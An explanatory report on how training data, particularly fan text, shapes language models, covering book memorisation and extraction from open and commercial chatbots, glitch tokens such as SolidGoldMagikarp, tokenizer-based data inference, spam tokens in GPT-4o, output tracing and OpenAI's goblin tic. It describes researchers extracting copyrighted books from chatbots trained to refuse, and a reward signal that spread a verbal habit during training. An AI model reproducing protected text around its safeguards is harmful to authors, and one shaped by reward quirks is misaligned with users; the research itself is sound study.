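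The next table compares Harry Potter with *Sandman Slim*, a much less famous fantasy novel by Richard Kadrey, using a higher probability threshold of 1 percent. Both books are in Books3, which was part of all three models' training data.

| Model | First Harry Potter book | *Sandman Slim* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.89% | 0.38% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.48% | 0.27% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.34% |

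A model can fail to memorise a book even when its training data includes a copy. Pythia could reproduce hardly any of Harry Potter, although its training data had the book and many quotations from it. The two Llama models are similar in size but differ greatly in how much of the book they can reproduce, so training choices must matter as well as size.

Low coverage also doesn't prove that a model has retained little of a book. When Cooper and colleagues used prompts of 800 tokens instead of 50, coverage of *Beloved* rose from 12.5 to nearly 80 percent.

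Commercial chatbots are harder to test because developers train them to refuse such requests and may also filter their output. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested four of them in August and September 2025 for *Extracting books from production language models* (2026). They still recovered 95.8 percent of the first Harry Potter book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8 percent from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3 percent from Grok 3 and 4.0 percent from GPT-4.1, counting only near-exact passages of at least 100 words. Each figure is from a single run with settings chosen for that model, so the figures can't be used to rank the models. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, so its 4.0 percent reflects its safeguards more than its memory. Developers have since replaced all four models.

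Harry Potter was exceptional here too. Ahmed and colleagues tried eleven books still in copyright, and most runs recovered 10 percent or less. They recovered none of *A Game of Thrones* from GPT-4.1, but the model still wrote, in its own words, scenes in which Ser Waymar Royce fights the Others, pale creatures from the book's prologue. The researchers say such output is common, though they didn't measure it. A model can evidently know a fictional world without being able to reproduce the book, so these coverage figures may greatly understate what models know about popular fiction.

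### Copies or quotations?

A model might know a book's wording because its training data contained complete copies, because people quote the book all over the web, or both. Several of these experiments help distinguish between these explanations.

The clearest evidence for copies comes from BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Google trained it on Wikipedia and the self-published novels in BookCorpus, with no general web text. On the missing-name test, it scored close to zero on famous books but 13 percent on *Fifty Shades of Grey*, which Chang and colleagues found in BookCorpus. The novel is one of the few books whose route into a model is known, and it began as fanfiction that E.L. James posted on FanFiction.net in about 2009.

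Microsoft didn't train Phi 4 on whole copyrighted books, so it shows how much of a book a model can learn from quotations alone. Cooper and colleagues tested it on *We Were Eight Years in Power*, a collection of essays by Ta-Nehisi Coates. Phi 4 could reproduce text in only four short stretches, which included a passage from the King James Bible and part of a speech by Barack Obama. Llama 3.1 70B, which had trained on the book, could reproduce most of it with longer prompts. Similarly, the seven largest models in the study could all reproduce text from the same two places in *Beloved*, both of which contain famous lines.

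This suggests that quotations produce isolated fragments and that copies produce long, continuous coverage. But Coates's essays have no fan community. If people have quoted nearly every page of Harry Potter somewhere, the fragments could join up, and the pattern would be much harder to interpret.

Another approach is to check whether the passages a model reproduces exist on the web. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, found that further training on some authors' books made three commercial models reproduce long passages from other books. They searched for the longest passages in two web corpora, including DCLM, that together contain more than 8 trillion tokens. About 90 percent of those longer than 150 words had no exact match, which seems to be strong evidence that the models learned them from complete books.

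Most of that evidence disappears when the search ignores capital letters and punctuation, because only about 13 percent of those passages are then missing from both corpora. The web contains nearly all the rest in some form, perhaps as quotations or pirated copies of whole books. Liu and colleagues also found 80 of their 81 test books in Books3 or Library Genesis, another pirated collection. Developers could therefore have used complete copies, but this doesn't prove that they did.

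The paper's headline result, that the models reproduced up to 85 to 90 percent of a book, is weaker evidence. Cooper, who led the 2025 study of open models, objects in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) that the measure counts any five matching words in a row, where researchers normally require about 37. The prompts were also detailed summaries of the passages, so a capable model could produce short matches without having memorised anything. Liu and colleagues' own breakdown supports the objection, since 76.6 percent of the words counted in their main experiment were in matches of only five to nine words.

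Cooper accepts the long passages as genuine, and they are the more interesting result for fan text. With GPT-4o, matches of more than 50 words covered 69 percent of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* and 44 percent each of *The Hunger Games* and *Twilight*, all of which have active fandoms. The next book on the list is *Sapiens*, a popular history of humankind, with 42 percent from Gemini 2.5 Pro. It has no such fandom, so popularity explains the four results better than fandom does.

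Popularity also makes the explanations hard to separate, because a widely read book has more pirated copies, study guides, quotations and fanfiction. Chang and colleagues suggest that popularity explains both a book's presence on the web and a model's memory of it. In Liu and colleagues' data, the number of Goodreads ratings had a rank correlation of 0.70 with how much of a book the models reproduced, though that figure relies on the five-word measure. Neither result distinguishes fans from other readers.

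Fan text probably contributes little to a model's memory of a book's exact wording, because fanfiction consists mostly of new sentences and wikis mostly paraphrase. But it can repeat facts about the fictional world far more often than the book does. A novel may mention a character's home town once, while a wiki repeats it on dozens of pages and fanfiction writers set hundreds of stories there. If frequency matters as much as the results of Kandpal et al. and Gu et al. imply, this repetition could push a minor fact past the threshold at which a model learns it.

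None of these studies directly tested how much fan writing contributes to a model's knowledge of a fictional world. A later section covers attempts to make a trained model unlearn Harry Potter, but a better test would be to repeat Kandpal and colleagues' retraining experiment and remove only the fan wikis and fanfiction. If the new model could still recite the books but could no longer name the minor characters' home towns, that would show what the fan writing had contributed. An easier test would compare books with similar numbers of copies and quotations online but very different amounts of fanfiction.

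## What do models' vocabularies reveal about over-represented communities?

A model's vocabulary, the fixed list of tokens it can read and write, offers clues about data that developers keep secret. Companies often publish the vocabulary of an otherwise closed model so that customers, who pay by the token, can estimate their costs. GPT-2's vocabulary includes the usernames of several people who commented extremely often on one small Reddit forum, so those names must have been very common in the text OpenAI used to build it. But later models that reused the vocabulary couldn't repeat the names, most likely because their training text hardly contained them.

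### How byte-pair encoding builds a vocabulary

Most current models use a vocabulary built by byte-pair encoding, a method developers run on a sample of text before they train the model. Its first tokens are single characters (strictly, bytes, the units in which computers store text). It then repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens into a new token until the vocabulary reaches the size the developer wants.

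Suppose the sample contains only the words "old" five times, "gold" three times and "wild" twice, and the developer allows three merges.

| Merge | Most frequent pair | Count | New token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | l + d | 10 | ld |
| 2 | o + ld | 8 | old |
| 3 | g + old | 3 | gold |

"Gold" is now a single token, while "wild" still takes three (w, i and ld). If one forum adds the word "karp" 20 times, all three merges build "karp" instead, and "gold" stays split into four tokens.

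The software usually splits text into words first, so merges don't cross word boundaries. A space before a word often becomes part of its token. The software numbers new tokens in the order it creates them. Each merged pair is no more common than the one merged before it, so a low number means a string was common.

A token is evidence that a string was frequent, but not that many people wrote it. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) examined StarCoder2, a programming model whose vocabulary was built from public data, and traced several of its tokens to single documents. One document, a list of solutions to a Wordle game sorted by dialect, gave the model tokens for Swiss German dialects.

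### SolidGoldMagikarp

Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) found the usernames by accident, as they describe in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*. They were studying embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent its tokens. When they grouped tokens with similar embeddings and looked for the token nearest the centre of each group, the same odd strings kept appearing, among them " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint". A web search turned up nothing useful, so they asked ChatGPT about the strings.

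ChatGPT couldn't repeat the strings. It reliably returned "distribute" for " SolidGoldMagikarp" and "182" for " TheNitromeFan", and with most of the others it stopped after the opening quotation mark. An older GPT-3 model, davinci-instruct-beta, produced evasions, misspellings and insults, such as "You're a jerk" when asked to repeat "StreamerBot".

Rumbelow and Watkins then asked davinci-instruct-beta to repeat all 50,257 tokens, and gave ChatGPT the few thousand that it had got wrong. This left 374 problem tokens. They classed 133 of these as "truly weird" and the other 241 as "merely confused", such as "bsite", which ChatGPT completed to "website". By 14 February 2023, OpenAI appeared to have fixed the problem in ChatGPT.

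The wrong answers depended on the model. According to *What are some of your favourite language model tokens?* (2023), a discussion on Twitter, text-davinci-003 reliably produced "distribute" where text-davinci-002 produced "disperse". Neither word has an obvious connection to the username or to Magikarp, the Pokémon it refers to.

*SolidGoldMagikarp II* (Rumbelow and Watkins, 2023) reports a follow-up test in which open models were given three examples of a string being repeated and then a new string to repeat. GPT-J, which uses GPT-2's vocabulary, repeated only 17 of 85 anomalous tokens, but all 100 ordinary English words and all 100 nonsense strings. GPT-J had presumably never seen most of the nonsense strings either, but byte-pair encoding splits them into short, familiar tokens. The difficulty was therefore with the tokens themselves, not with unfamiliar strings in general. A reader's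 experiment in the comments on *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* fits this explanation. When the reader spelled the name with a capital K, which breaks it into several tokens, ChatGPT discussed it without difficulty.

### The people and games behind the tokens

Six of the strange tokens come from usernames on r/counting, a Reddit forum where members count upwards together, one number per comment. The usernames are SolidGoldMagikarp, TheNitromeFan, RandomRedditorWithNo, Smartstocks, Adinida and davidjl123, which appears in the vocabulary as " davidjl". Willison (2023) reports in *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"* that davidjl123 had posted there 163,477 times.

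The names may have entered the data through the comments themselves. A reader found another possible source on the code-sharing site GitHub, in a page belonging to a bot that updates the forum's leaderboard.

The token numbers show roughly how common the names were, with lower numbers for more common strings. " davidjl" is number 23,282, slightly ahead of " runway" at 23,443, and " SolidGoldMagikarp" is number 43,453, well ahead of " Kardashian" at 48,099. The sample therefore contained "davidjl", one commenter's name, at least as often as the word "runway", so the name was heavily over-represented relative to its prominence in the real world.

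A third post, *SolidGoldMagikarp III*, traces another group of tokens to *Puzzle & Dragons*, a Japanese mobile game. The group includes "Dragonbound", "Mechdragon", "Skydragon", "TAMADRA", the character name "Leilan", and fragments of the names of the Japanese gods Amaterasu and Tsukuyomi. The Japanese token for "thirty-one" probably belongs to it too, because the game once had a dungeon sponsored by Baskin-Robbins, an ice cream chain known for its 31 flavours.

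Fans may not have written the text behind these tokens, since some of the strings are common on the game's official websites. The same may be true of many of the other tokens. Ten come from the space-flight game *Kerbal Space Program* and several more from *Minecraft*, but they are mostly software-generated labels from save files and logs. Player communities may well have put these files online, since players post them when they want help with a crash or a bug. Other tokens, such as "BuyableInstoreAndOnline", come from the software behind online shops and have nothing to do with fans.

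### Why models couldn't repeat the names

Researchers mostly agree that the cause is how rarely these tokens appear in the training text. A token's embedding starts out random and gains meaning only through training on text that contains the token. With so little of that text, the rest of the network receives a more or less meaningless signal when someone types the token. Training also lowers the probability of every token that isn't the correct next one, so a token that is never correct ends up with almost no chance of appearing in the output.

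This happens when developers build the vocabulary from one dataset and train the model on another. A quality filter would probably remove comments that contain only a number, and the usernames may have disappeared with them.

The best evidence comes from models that share a vocabulary but were trained on different data. Land and Bartolo used embeddings to pick out the 2 percent of each model's tokens that looked least trained. They then prompted the model to repeat each token and counted it as under-trained if its probability stayed below 1 percent.

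| Vocabulary | Model | Under-trained tokens, out of those tested |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | GPT-2 XL | 67 of 999 |
| GPT-2 | Phi-2 | 103 of 999 |
| GPT-2 | GPT-J | 200 of 999 |
| GPT-NeoX | GPT-NeoX 20B | 10 of 993 |
| GPT-NeoX | OLMo v1.7 7B | 178 of 993 |

GPT-NeoX's vocabulary and training data both came from the Pile, and it has very few under-trained tokens. OLMo uses the same vocabulary but was trained on other data, and it has 18 times as many. " SolidGoldMagikarp" is confirmed as under-trained in GPT-J and Phi-2 but not in GPT-2, the model for which OpenAI built the vocabulary. Because OLMo's training data is public, Land and Bartolo could also compare its embeddings with how often each token occurred in training, and they found that the two were closely related.

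A mismatch between datasets doesn't explain every case. Byte-pair encoding keeps the intermediate pieces of a long token, and a model may almost never see those pieces on their own. " TheNitrome" and " TheNitromeFan" have consecutive numbers, 42,089 and 42,090, which suggests that the shorter string rarely occurred outside the longer one. *A new class of glitch tokens* reports that the fragment " practition" appears only 13 times in OpenWebText, a re-creation of GPT-2's training data, mostly in misspellings. It also expresses doubt that developers excluded most of the strange tokens from training.

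The SolidGoldMagikarp case is therefore poor evidence that fan text shapes what models write. The counting forum had a large effect on the vocabulary, but the strange outputs came from too little training on its members' usernames, not from strong associations with them. There are hints of weak associations: ChatGPT read some of the usernames as numbers, which would make sense if it had occasionally seen them in counting threads. When asked to repeat the Japanese for "dragon caller", davinci-instruct-beta answered with "Dragonbound", another term from the same game.

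Under-trained tokens are still common in later models, typically 0.1 to 1 percent of the vocabulary, but few of Land and Bartolo's examples from those models relate to fans. Many are code fragments, such as "$PostalCodesNL" in the vocabulary of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and others are rare foreign words. Willison (2025), in *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1*, describes a similar token, " Nameeee", which the DeepSeek models treated as an emoji or a mathematical expression.

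### Estimating a data mixture from the order of merges

Individual tokens say little about how much of the data came from each source. The order of the merges contains more information, and Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixture Inference*, found a way to use it. They take sample text from each category of interest, such as English web pages or computer code, and apply the published merges one at a time. At every step, the pair that the developer's software merged next must have been the most frequent pair in the hidden data. This gives an inequality for every competing pair:

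Σᵢ αᵢ × cᵢ(merged pair) ≥ Σᵢ αᵢ × cᵢ(other pair)

Here αᵢ is the unknown share of category i, and cᵢ is how often a pair occurs in the sample from that category after the earlier merges.

For example, suppose the hidden data consists of forum posts and news, and α is the share made up of forum posts. Pair X occurs 50 times per thousand words in forum posts and 10 times in news, while pair Y occurs 10 times in forum posts and 30 times in news. If the software merged X first, then 50α + 10(1 − α) must be at least 10α + 30(1 − α), so forum posts made up at least a third of the data. Thousands of such comparisons narrow the range. Since the samples never match the hidden data exactly, the method finds the shares that violate the inequalities least.

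Hayase and colleagues tested this on vocabularies they built from known mixtures. With five languages, the typical error was about 0.02 percentage points. With five kinds of text (web pages, books, Wikipedia, academic papers and code), which share much more vocabulary than the languages do, it was about 1.3 points.

Applied to commercial vocabularies, the method gives estimates of the data used to build them. That data was an estimated 99 percent English for GPT-2, 63 percent code for GPT-3.5, and 39 percent non-English for GPT-4o. For the vocabulary of the first two generations of Claude, the estimate is 58 percent code and 17 percent books.

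These estimates describe the text used to build the vocabulary, which may differ from the text used to train the model. For Meta's first Llama model, the estimate is 23 percent books, whereas Meta reported 4.5 percent for the training data. Hayase and colleagues suspect that Meta built the vocabulary from a different mixture. The method also requires samples that resemble the hidden data. When the researchers used Wikipedia articles as samples for vocabularies built from web pages in ten languages, the typical error rose from about 0.015 to 1.7 percentage points.

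None of the categories was fan text. The method could include it if someone supplied samples of fan wikis and fanfiction, but an error of more than a percentage point would be large for a source that probably makes up only a few percent of the data. Without its own category, fanfiction might count partly as books, because its prose resembles that of novels. This could partly explain why GPT-2's vocabulary data appears to be 15 percent books even though OpenAI collected it from links on Reddit. Hayase and colleagues attribute the result to WebText containing more books than OpenAI realised.

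### Spam in GPT-4o's Chinese vocabulary

The clearest recent case of over-representation in a vocabulary involves spammers rather than fans. For *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had six experts label every token in GPT-4o's vocabulary with at least three Chinese characters, more than 1,600 in total. The experts judged 773 (46.6 percent) to be polluted, including 459 related to online gambling and 219 to pornography. The definition of "polluted" is broad and also covers phrases such as "watch online".

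Spam is extremely repetitive. On one Chinese news page in a public corpus, the name of a lottery game appears 67 times, always above or below the otherwise normal text. Repetitive official language can also get its own tokens. *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (2024) mentions "socialism with Chinese characteristics" as a prominent token unrelated to spam.

Zhang and colleagues found no polluted tokens in GPT-4's vocabulary and suggest that its data may have been cleaner. This is weak evidence of cleaner data, because GPT-4 has few long Chinese tokens. Llama 3's vocabulary contains all of GPT-4's tokens plus about 28,000 more, yet the study's percentages imply that only about 104 of its tokens are long Chinese ones.

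GPT-4o repeated 96 percent of the normal long tokens correctly but only 54 percent of the polluted ones. GPT-4 Turbo, which has to split the polluted strings into shorter tokens, repeated all of them. The pattern is the same as with SolidGoldMagikarp, but Zhang and colleagues explain it somewhat differently. A model that receives one of these tokens tends to produce others, so they believe that the spam was in the pretraining data but not in the data for later stages of training.

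They also estimated how much of GPT-4o's Chinese data came from pages that mention a particular Japanese adult film actress, whose name is token 185,946. The calculation has two steps:

- They assume that a token's frequency falls with its number in roughly the same way in every corpus, and fit this relationship to public corpora. It implies that the name makes up 0.000085 percent of the Chinese text.
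- They divide this by the name's share of the text on Common Crawl pages that mention it. The result is that such pages make up about 0.5 percent of the Chinese data.

As a check, they added such pages to the Pile until these made up 0.5 percent of it, then built a new vocabulary. The name became token 181,497, close to its position in GPT-4o's vocabulary. But the Pile is almost entirely English, so it isn't clear that this confirms an estimate for Chinese text. On a corpus they could inspect, their method estimated that 3.13 percent of the Chinese text was polluted, when the true figure was 2.14 percent. The 0.5 percent estimate could easily be off by a larger factor, since it also assumes that OpenAI's pages mention the name as densely as Common Crawl's do.

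Their estimate that the name appears 2.6 times as often as a polite Chinese word for "hello" seems to be mostly an effect of length, because the formula weights tokens by their size and the name has five characters while the greeting has two. The greeting is token 188,633, so the two strings were probably about equally common, which would still be a remarkable amount of text about one actress.

OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, use nearly the same vocabulary, and anyone can inspect their embeddings. In *What GPT-OSS leaks about OpenAI's training data*, the blogger fi-le found about 936 tokens with unusually small embeddings, and concluded from the wider analysis that GPT-5 had trained on phrases from adult websites. If so, these phrases were in the training data as well as in the text used to build the vocabulary. A comment on the post objects that many things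 affect the size of an embedding, and that small values indicate unused tokens only under certain training settings. Land and Bartolo's experience supports the objection, because they had to use a different measure to find under-trained tokens in the first version of OLMo, which was trained without one of these settings, weight decay, which gradually shrinks a model's parameters.

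## Which unexpected outputs have been traced to fan text?

Several odd outputs show that a model had trained on amateur fiction or on text about a game, but in none of the well-known cases has anyone proved that particular fan documents caused the output. OpenAI investigated why its models often mentioned goblins and traced most of the cause to post-training.

### How to trace an output

The weakest evidence is a reader's impression that an output resembles fanfiction. Brooding heroes and slow romances, for example, appear in published romance novels as well as in fanfiction. People also tend to remember the outputs that reminded them of fanfiction and forget the rest.

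A term that only one community uses is better evidence, because a model is very unlikely to invent it. The term has to be absent from the prompt, or the model may only be repeating it. It also has to be exclusive to the community, which is hard to check across billions of web pages. Even finding the right community may not explain the output. SolidGoldMagikarp was a member of the counting forum, but ChatGPT's strange answers came from too little training on the name.

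If a model's training data is public, one can search it for the model's exact words. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this for the OLMo models, which were trained on about 4.6 trillion tokens. The tool finds every stretch of a response that appears word for word in the data and isn't part of a longer match. It multiplies the frequencies of the tokens in each stretch and keeps the stretches with the lowest products, which tend to be long and contain unusual words. For each one, it retrieves up to ten documents and ranks them by how well their words match the whole conversation. The whole process takes about four and a half seconds for a typical response.

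In one example from Liu and colleagues, OLMo wrote a story in the style of J.R.R. Tolkien that included the words "I'm going on an adventure." Their tool matched the phrase to a piece of fan fiction about hobbits in the training data. OLMo may have learned it elsewhere, because Bilbo Baggins shouts the line in the 2012 film of *The Hobbit*, and reviews and jokes about the film quote it. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the documents the tool retrieves as causes of the output.

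Exact matching also misses sources when the wording changes slightly. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. The tool did well on snippets of 7 tokens. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, every new name broke the match, so the tool scored about 30 to 45 points lower than a rival method on a 100-point measure of how highly each ranked the true source. The search could also miss a fanfiction passage that a model copied with the characters' names changed.

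### Estimating causes with influence functions

Influence functions estimate how an output would change if a document had counted for more in training. For a training document z and an output y, the estimate is

influence of z on y = ∇log P(y)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × ∇log P(z)

Here ∇log P(z) is the direction in which a small change to the parameters most increases the probability of the document, and ∇log P(y) is the corresponding direction for the output. If the two directions largely agree, training on the document makes the output more likely. The Hessian, H, describes how sharply the loss curves as the parameters move. Its inverse, H⁻¹, accounts for training moving the parameters much more easily in some directions than in others.

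For a model with billions of parameters, H has billions of rows and columns, so researchers have to approximate it. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, approximated it for models with up to 52 billion parameters. They found that the patterns of influence became more abstract as models grew, so a search for matching words would miss some influential documents. They also found that influence fell to almost nothing when key phrases appeared in reverse order. A wiki sentence that gives a character's name and then her home planet may therefore have little influence on the model's response to a prompt that gives the planet and asks for the name.

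A later paper, *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024), covered more data. It describes TrackStar, a method that its developers applied to an 8-billion-parameter model they had trained on C4. They scored all 365 million passages in C4, without first narrowing the search to passages that shared words with the output.

How accurate such scores are is less clear. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that influence functions performed poorly in most of their tests. They attribute this partly to the approximations, but also to a more basic problem: a change in a model's parameters doesn't always correspond to a change in what it writes.

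The usual way to check these scores is to train many models on random subsets of the data and see whether the scores predict how the models' outputs differ. *STRIDE* (2026) reports this check for models with 286 million to 1.38 billion parameters, using 256 subsets for each size. Scores from TracIn, an older method, had a correlation of only 0.09 to 0.15 with the actual differences, where 1 would be perfect. The new method did better, but the models were far smaller than those behind current chatbots.

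Outputs may be especially hard to trace to fan text. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) reports that attribution gets worse when the corpus contains redundant documents and distractors, and fan archives are full of both. If ten thousand stories repeat a fact, removing any one of them barely changes the model, and thousands more mention the same characters without stating the fact. Some developers have given up on estimating which training text caused a large model's outputs. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) calls the calculation intractable at its scale and searches for related text instead, which it describes as a proxy "rather than a faithful or causal account".

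### Retraining without the source

The most direct test is to train a second model without the source and compare the two. Roland and So (2026) did this in *Generative AI & Fictionality* with BERT, which predicts hidden words from the words on both sides. They trained one version on 2 billion words of Wikipedia and another on the same amount of text, a quarter of it from self-published novels.

On novels kept out of training, the version with fiction correctly guessed 66 percent of the hidden words, and the Wikipedia version 54 percent. The losses differed by about one bit per word, so training on fiction roughly doubled the probability the model gave to a typical correct word. On Wikipedia articles, the version with fiction did slightly worse overall, at 63 percent against 65, but better on a few dozen words, including "you", "she", "could" and "know".

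Roland and So also had the models generate sentences by repeatedly hiding a word and filling it in. The Wikipedia version produced sentences about elections, birds' nests and hit singles. About half of the sentences from the version with fiction included dialogue, such as "wait. our man died?" Another quarter described what characters did or felt.

These differences are much easier to attribute than a matching phrase, because the two versions differed only in their training text. However, the comparison measures the combined effect of 500 million words of novels, so it can't show which novel taught the model a particular phrase. The novels also weren't fanfiction, and BERT is tiny by current standards. To repeat the test on a large chatbot, a developer would have to pay for a second full training run. The cases that follow all have weaker evidence.

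### Sudowrite and the omegaverse

In 2023 fans noticed that Sudowrite, a writing assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-3, could write stories that followed the conventions of the omegaverse. In this mostly erotic genre of fanfiction, every character is an alpha, a beta or an omega, categories loosely based on dubious ideas about wolf packs. Omegas go into heat, can bear children and mate for life with an alpha. Fans have invented many terms for the genre.

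*Wired* magazine treated the genre as a test of what text AI companies collect. Its reporter Rose Eveleth wrote that the terms appear "within fan fiction and nowhere else", in a passage quoted in The Mary Sue's *One of Fanfiction's Most Notorious Genres Just Exposed AI Program*. That isn't quite true, because according to the same article, the omegaverse has become a genre of erotica in its own right. One professionally published author tried to claim copyright in it, and videos about the dispute introduced the genre to people who had never read any. A model could have picked up the terms from e-books, reviews or discussions of the dispute.

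The outputs are still good evidence that the model had trained on some kind of omegaverse writing. Unless the prompts supplied the genre's rules and vocabulary, the model probably learned them from such text. Fans probably wrote most of it, and a fairly small amount could have been enough for the model to learn the terms, because hardly anyone else uses them.

Some press accounts went further. The Mary Sue wrote that there was "no question" that some of the data came from sites like AO3. Gizmodo's *Chatbots Have Stolen Fanfiction From a Gift Culture* reported that *Wired* had proved that Sudowrite was trained on AO3. It also said that the genre had developed on AO3, though fans usually trace it to stories about the television series *Supernatural* on LiveJournal, an older blogging site. Futurism's *Is the internet ready for AI-generated fan fiction?* was more careful and said only that the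 outputs had led to "suspicion".

AO3 is still a likely source, for a reason unrelated to Sudowrite's stories. Its parent organisation, the Organization for Transformative Works (OTW), says that Common Crawl's data included text from AO3. *AI and Data Scraping on the Archive* gives this as the reason OTW blocked Common Crawl in December 2022. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 two years earlier, mostly on text from Common Crawl.

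Gizmodo almost certainly overestimates how much fanfiction was in OpenAI's training data. Its article puts AO3 at 32 billion words in 2019 and concludes that most or all of them were in the data. At a typical rate of three words to every four tokens, 32 billion words is about 43 billion tokens, or more than a tenth of the 410 billion tokens of filtered web pages available for GPT-3. Creative writing of every kind made up only 5.4 percent of the text that the DCLM classifier selected. OpenAI used a different filter, but one archive is unlikely to have supplied about twice the share that all creative writing has in DCLM.

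It isn't clear which company's training was responsible. A Sudowrite representative told Gizmodo that the company used OpenAI's models and "their own models". The omegaverse text could have been in the data OpenAI used to train GPT-3 or in the data Sudowrite used for further training.

Omegaverse terms can't identify AO3 as the source, because people post omegaverse stories in many other places. If Sudowrite had continued an ordinary opening with AO3's own layout of ratings, warnings and pairings, that layout would very likely have come from AO3 or a copy of it.

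### The recurring characters of AI Dungeon

The source is much clearer in AI Dungeon, a text game in which the player types any action and a language model narrates what happens next. Nick Walton, a student at Brigham Young University, built the first version in 2019 with a small version of GPT-2. Later that year he switched to the largest GPT-2 model, with 1.5 billion parameters, and trained it further on stories from ChooseYourStory, a site for amateur interactive fiction. 50 Years of Text Games' *2019* gives this history and reports that the game had more than a million players by February 2020.

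Players of AI Dungeon 2 noticed that the same characters kept appearing in stories where they didn't belong. The fan-edited TV Tropes page *YMMV / AI Dungeon 2* lists several, including Count Grey, who has godlike powers and derails the plot; Dr. Kovas, a mad scientist; and the svelks, usually a race of intelligent beings. According to the page, someone examined the ChooseYourStory texts in 2021 and found that many of these characters came from there, mostly from stories in which they committed rape, torture or mass murder.

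TV Tropes is a weak source, but 50 Years of Text Games reports that writers on the story site noticed the connection too. Some were upset to find their stories in a public GitHub account, and later saw that some of their characters' names came up suspiciously often in the game.

This is the strongest of the cases involving amateur fiction, because the names are unusual and we know which stories the model trained on last. It would be stronger still if someone gave the original GPT-2, which is public, and Walton's version the same openings and compared how often Count Grey appears in their outputs. This would be a form of the retraining test that needs little compute, since the extra stories are the main difference between the two models.

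A count would also help distinguish these characters from names that recur for other reasons. For example, many of the game's fantasy stories are set in the kingdom of Larion only because a person wrote it into the opening text. Players also list a vampire called Victoria and a professor called Mr. Reynolds, but these names are common enough that GPT-2 could have produced them without the extra stories.

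The case doesn't tell us much about fan text in pretraining, though. *Here Be Dragons* puts the extra training text at 30 megabytes, less than a thousandth of the 40 gigabytes in WebText. The stories had a large effect because Walton trained the model on them alone, after all its other training. If they had been mixed into WebText, they would probably have had far less effect on unrelated adventures. The writers also invented their own characters, so the stories are amateur fiction but not fan text in the sense of writing about an existing franchise.

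### A search for tea in Pokémon

Sometimes a model applies facts about one game to another. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on the model, describes how Gemini 2.5 Pro played the 1990s game *Pokémon Blue*, in which a thirsty guard blocks the road until the player gives him a drink from a vending machine. In the remakes *FireRed* and *LeafGreen*, the player has to bring him Tea, a special item that doesn't exist in the original. Gemini concluded several times that it needed the Tea and spent many hours looking for it.

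Nothing in *Pokémon Blue* could have suggested that item, so the idea almost certainly came from training text about the remakes. Google's report also attributes such errors to pretraining. For a second run, the model was told to act as a completely new player and disregard what it knew about the game, partly to reduce these errors.

The item's name shows what the text was about, but not who wrote it. Fans are the most likely authors, because they write most of the free walkthroughs and wiki pages that explain how to get past each obstacle. But official strategy guides contain the same instruction, and outsiders can't search Google's training data to check.

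The mistake resembles knowledge overshadowing, described in an earlier section. A walkthrough for the remake mentions the same town and guard as one for the original, and differs only in a few details such as the Tea. Testing this explanation would require knowing how much text Gemini's training data contained about each version.

The hours of searching are poor evidence of how strongly Gemini associated the guard with the Tea. Google's report says that Gemini often fixated on false beliefs while playing, and connects this with the way the system set goals and with a second copy of Gemini that gave guidance. If the system had been quicker to abandon a failed goal, a wrong fact from a walkthrough might have delayed it by only a few minutes.

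### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI, which had the data to check, did not attribute ChatGPT's frequent mentions of goblins to fantasy games or fan fiction, the obvious candidates. According to its *Where the goblins came from* (2026), users complained about the overfamiliar manner of GPT-5.1 after its launch in November 2025. A safety researcher who had noticed some mentions of goblins asked for them to be included in the investigation. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52 percent. Most of these were metaphors, such as a "little goblin" in an otherwise ordinary answer.

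The numbers rose again with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found that mentions of goblins were concentrated in responses written with "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. Nerdy responses were only 2.5 percent of the total but contained 66.7 percent of the goblin mentions, which is about 78 times as many per response as in the rest.

OpenAI argues that a broad internet trend would have spread the goblins more evenly across responses. This makes such a trend an unlikely cause, but it doesn't rule out fan text. The Nerdy personality's instructions described the model as "unapologetically nerdy" and playful. Those words could act as a source cue for text by fantasy gamers, who have more reason than most people to mention goblins. That would also concentrate the goblins in Nerdy responses.

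OpenAI found better evidence when it examined its training rewards. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many answers to the same task, each answer is scored by a reward signal, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. OpenAI compared answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality was higher for answers with those words in 76.2 percent of the datasets.

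This explained the Nerdy responses but not the goblins in other responses, so OpenAI tracked how often the words appeared over the course of training. As the words became more common in responses with the Nerdy instructions, they increased by nearly the same proportion in responses without the instructions, even though the reward applied only when the instructions were present. OpenAI concludes that the habit spread from responses with the instructions to those without.

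Reusing a model's own answers as training examples can spread a habit further. OpenAI searched the example answers used to train GPT-5.5 and found many that mentioned goblins and gremlins. It also found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become verbal tics, while most mentions of frogs were relevant. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did.

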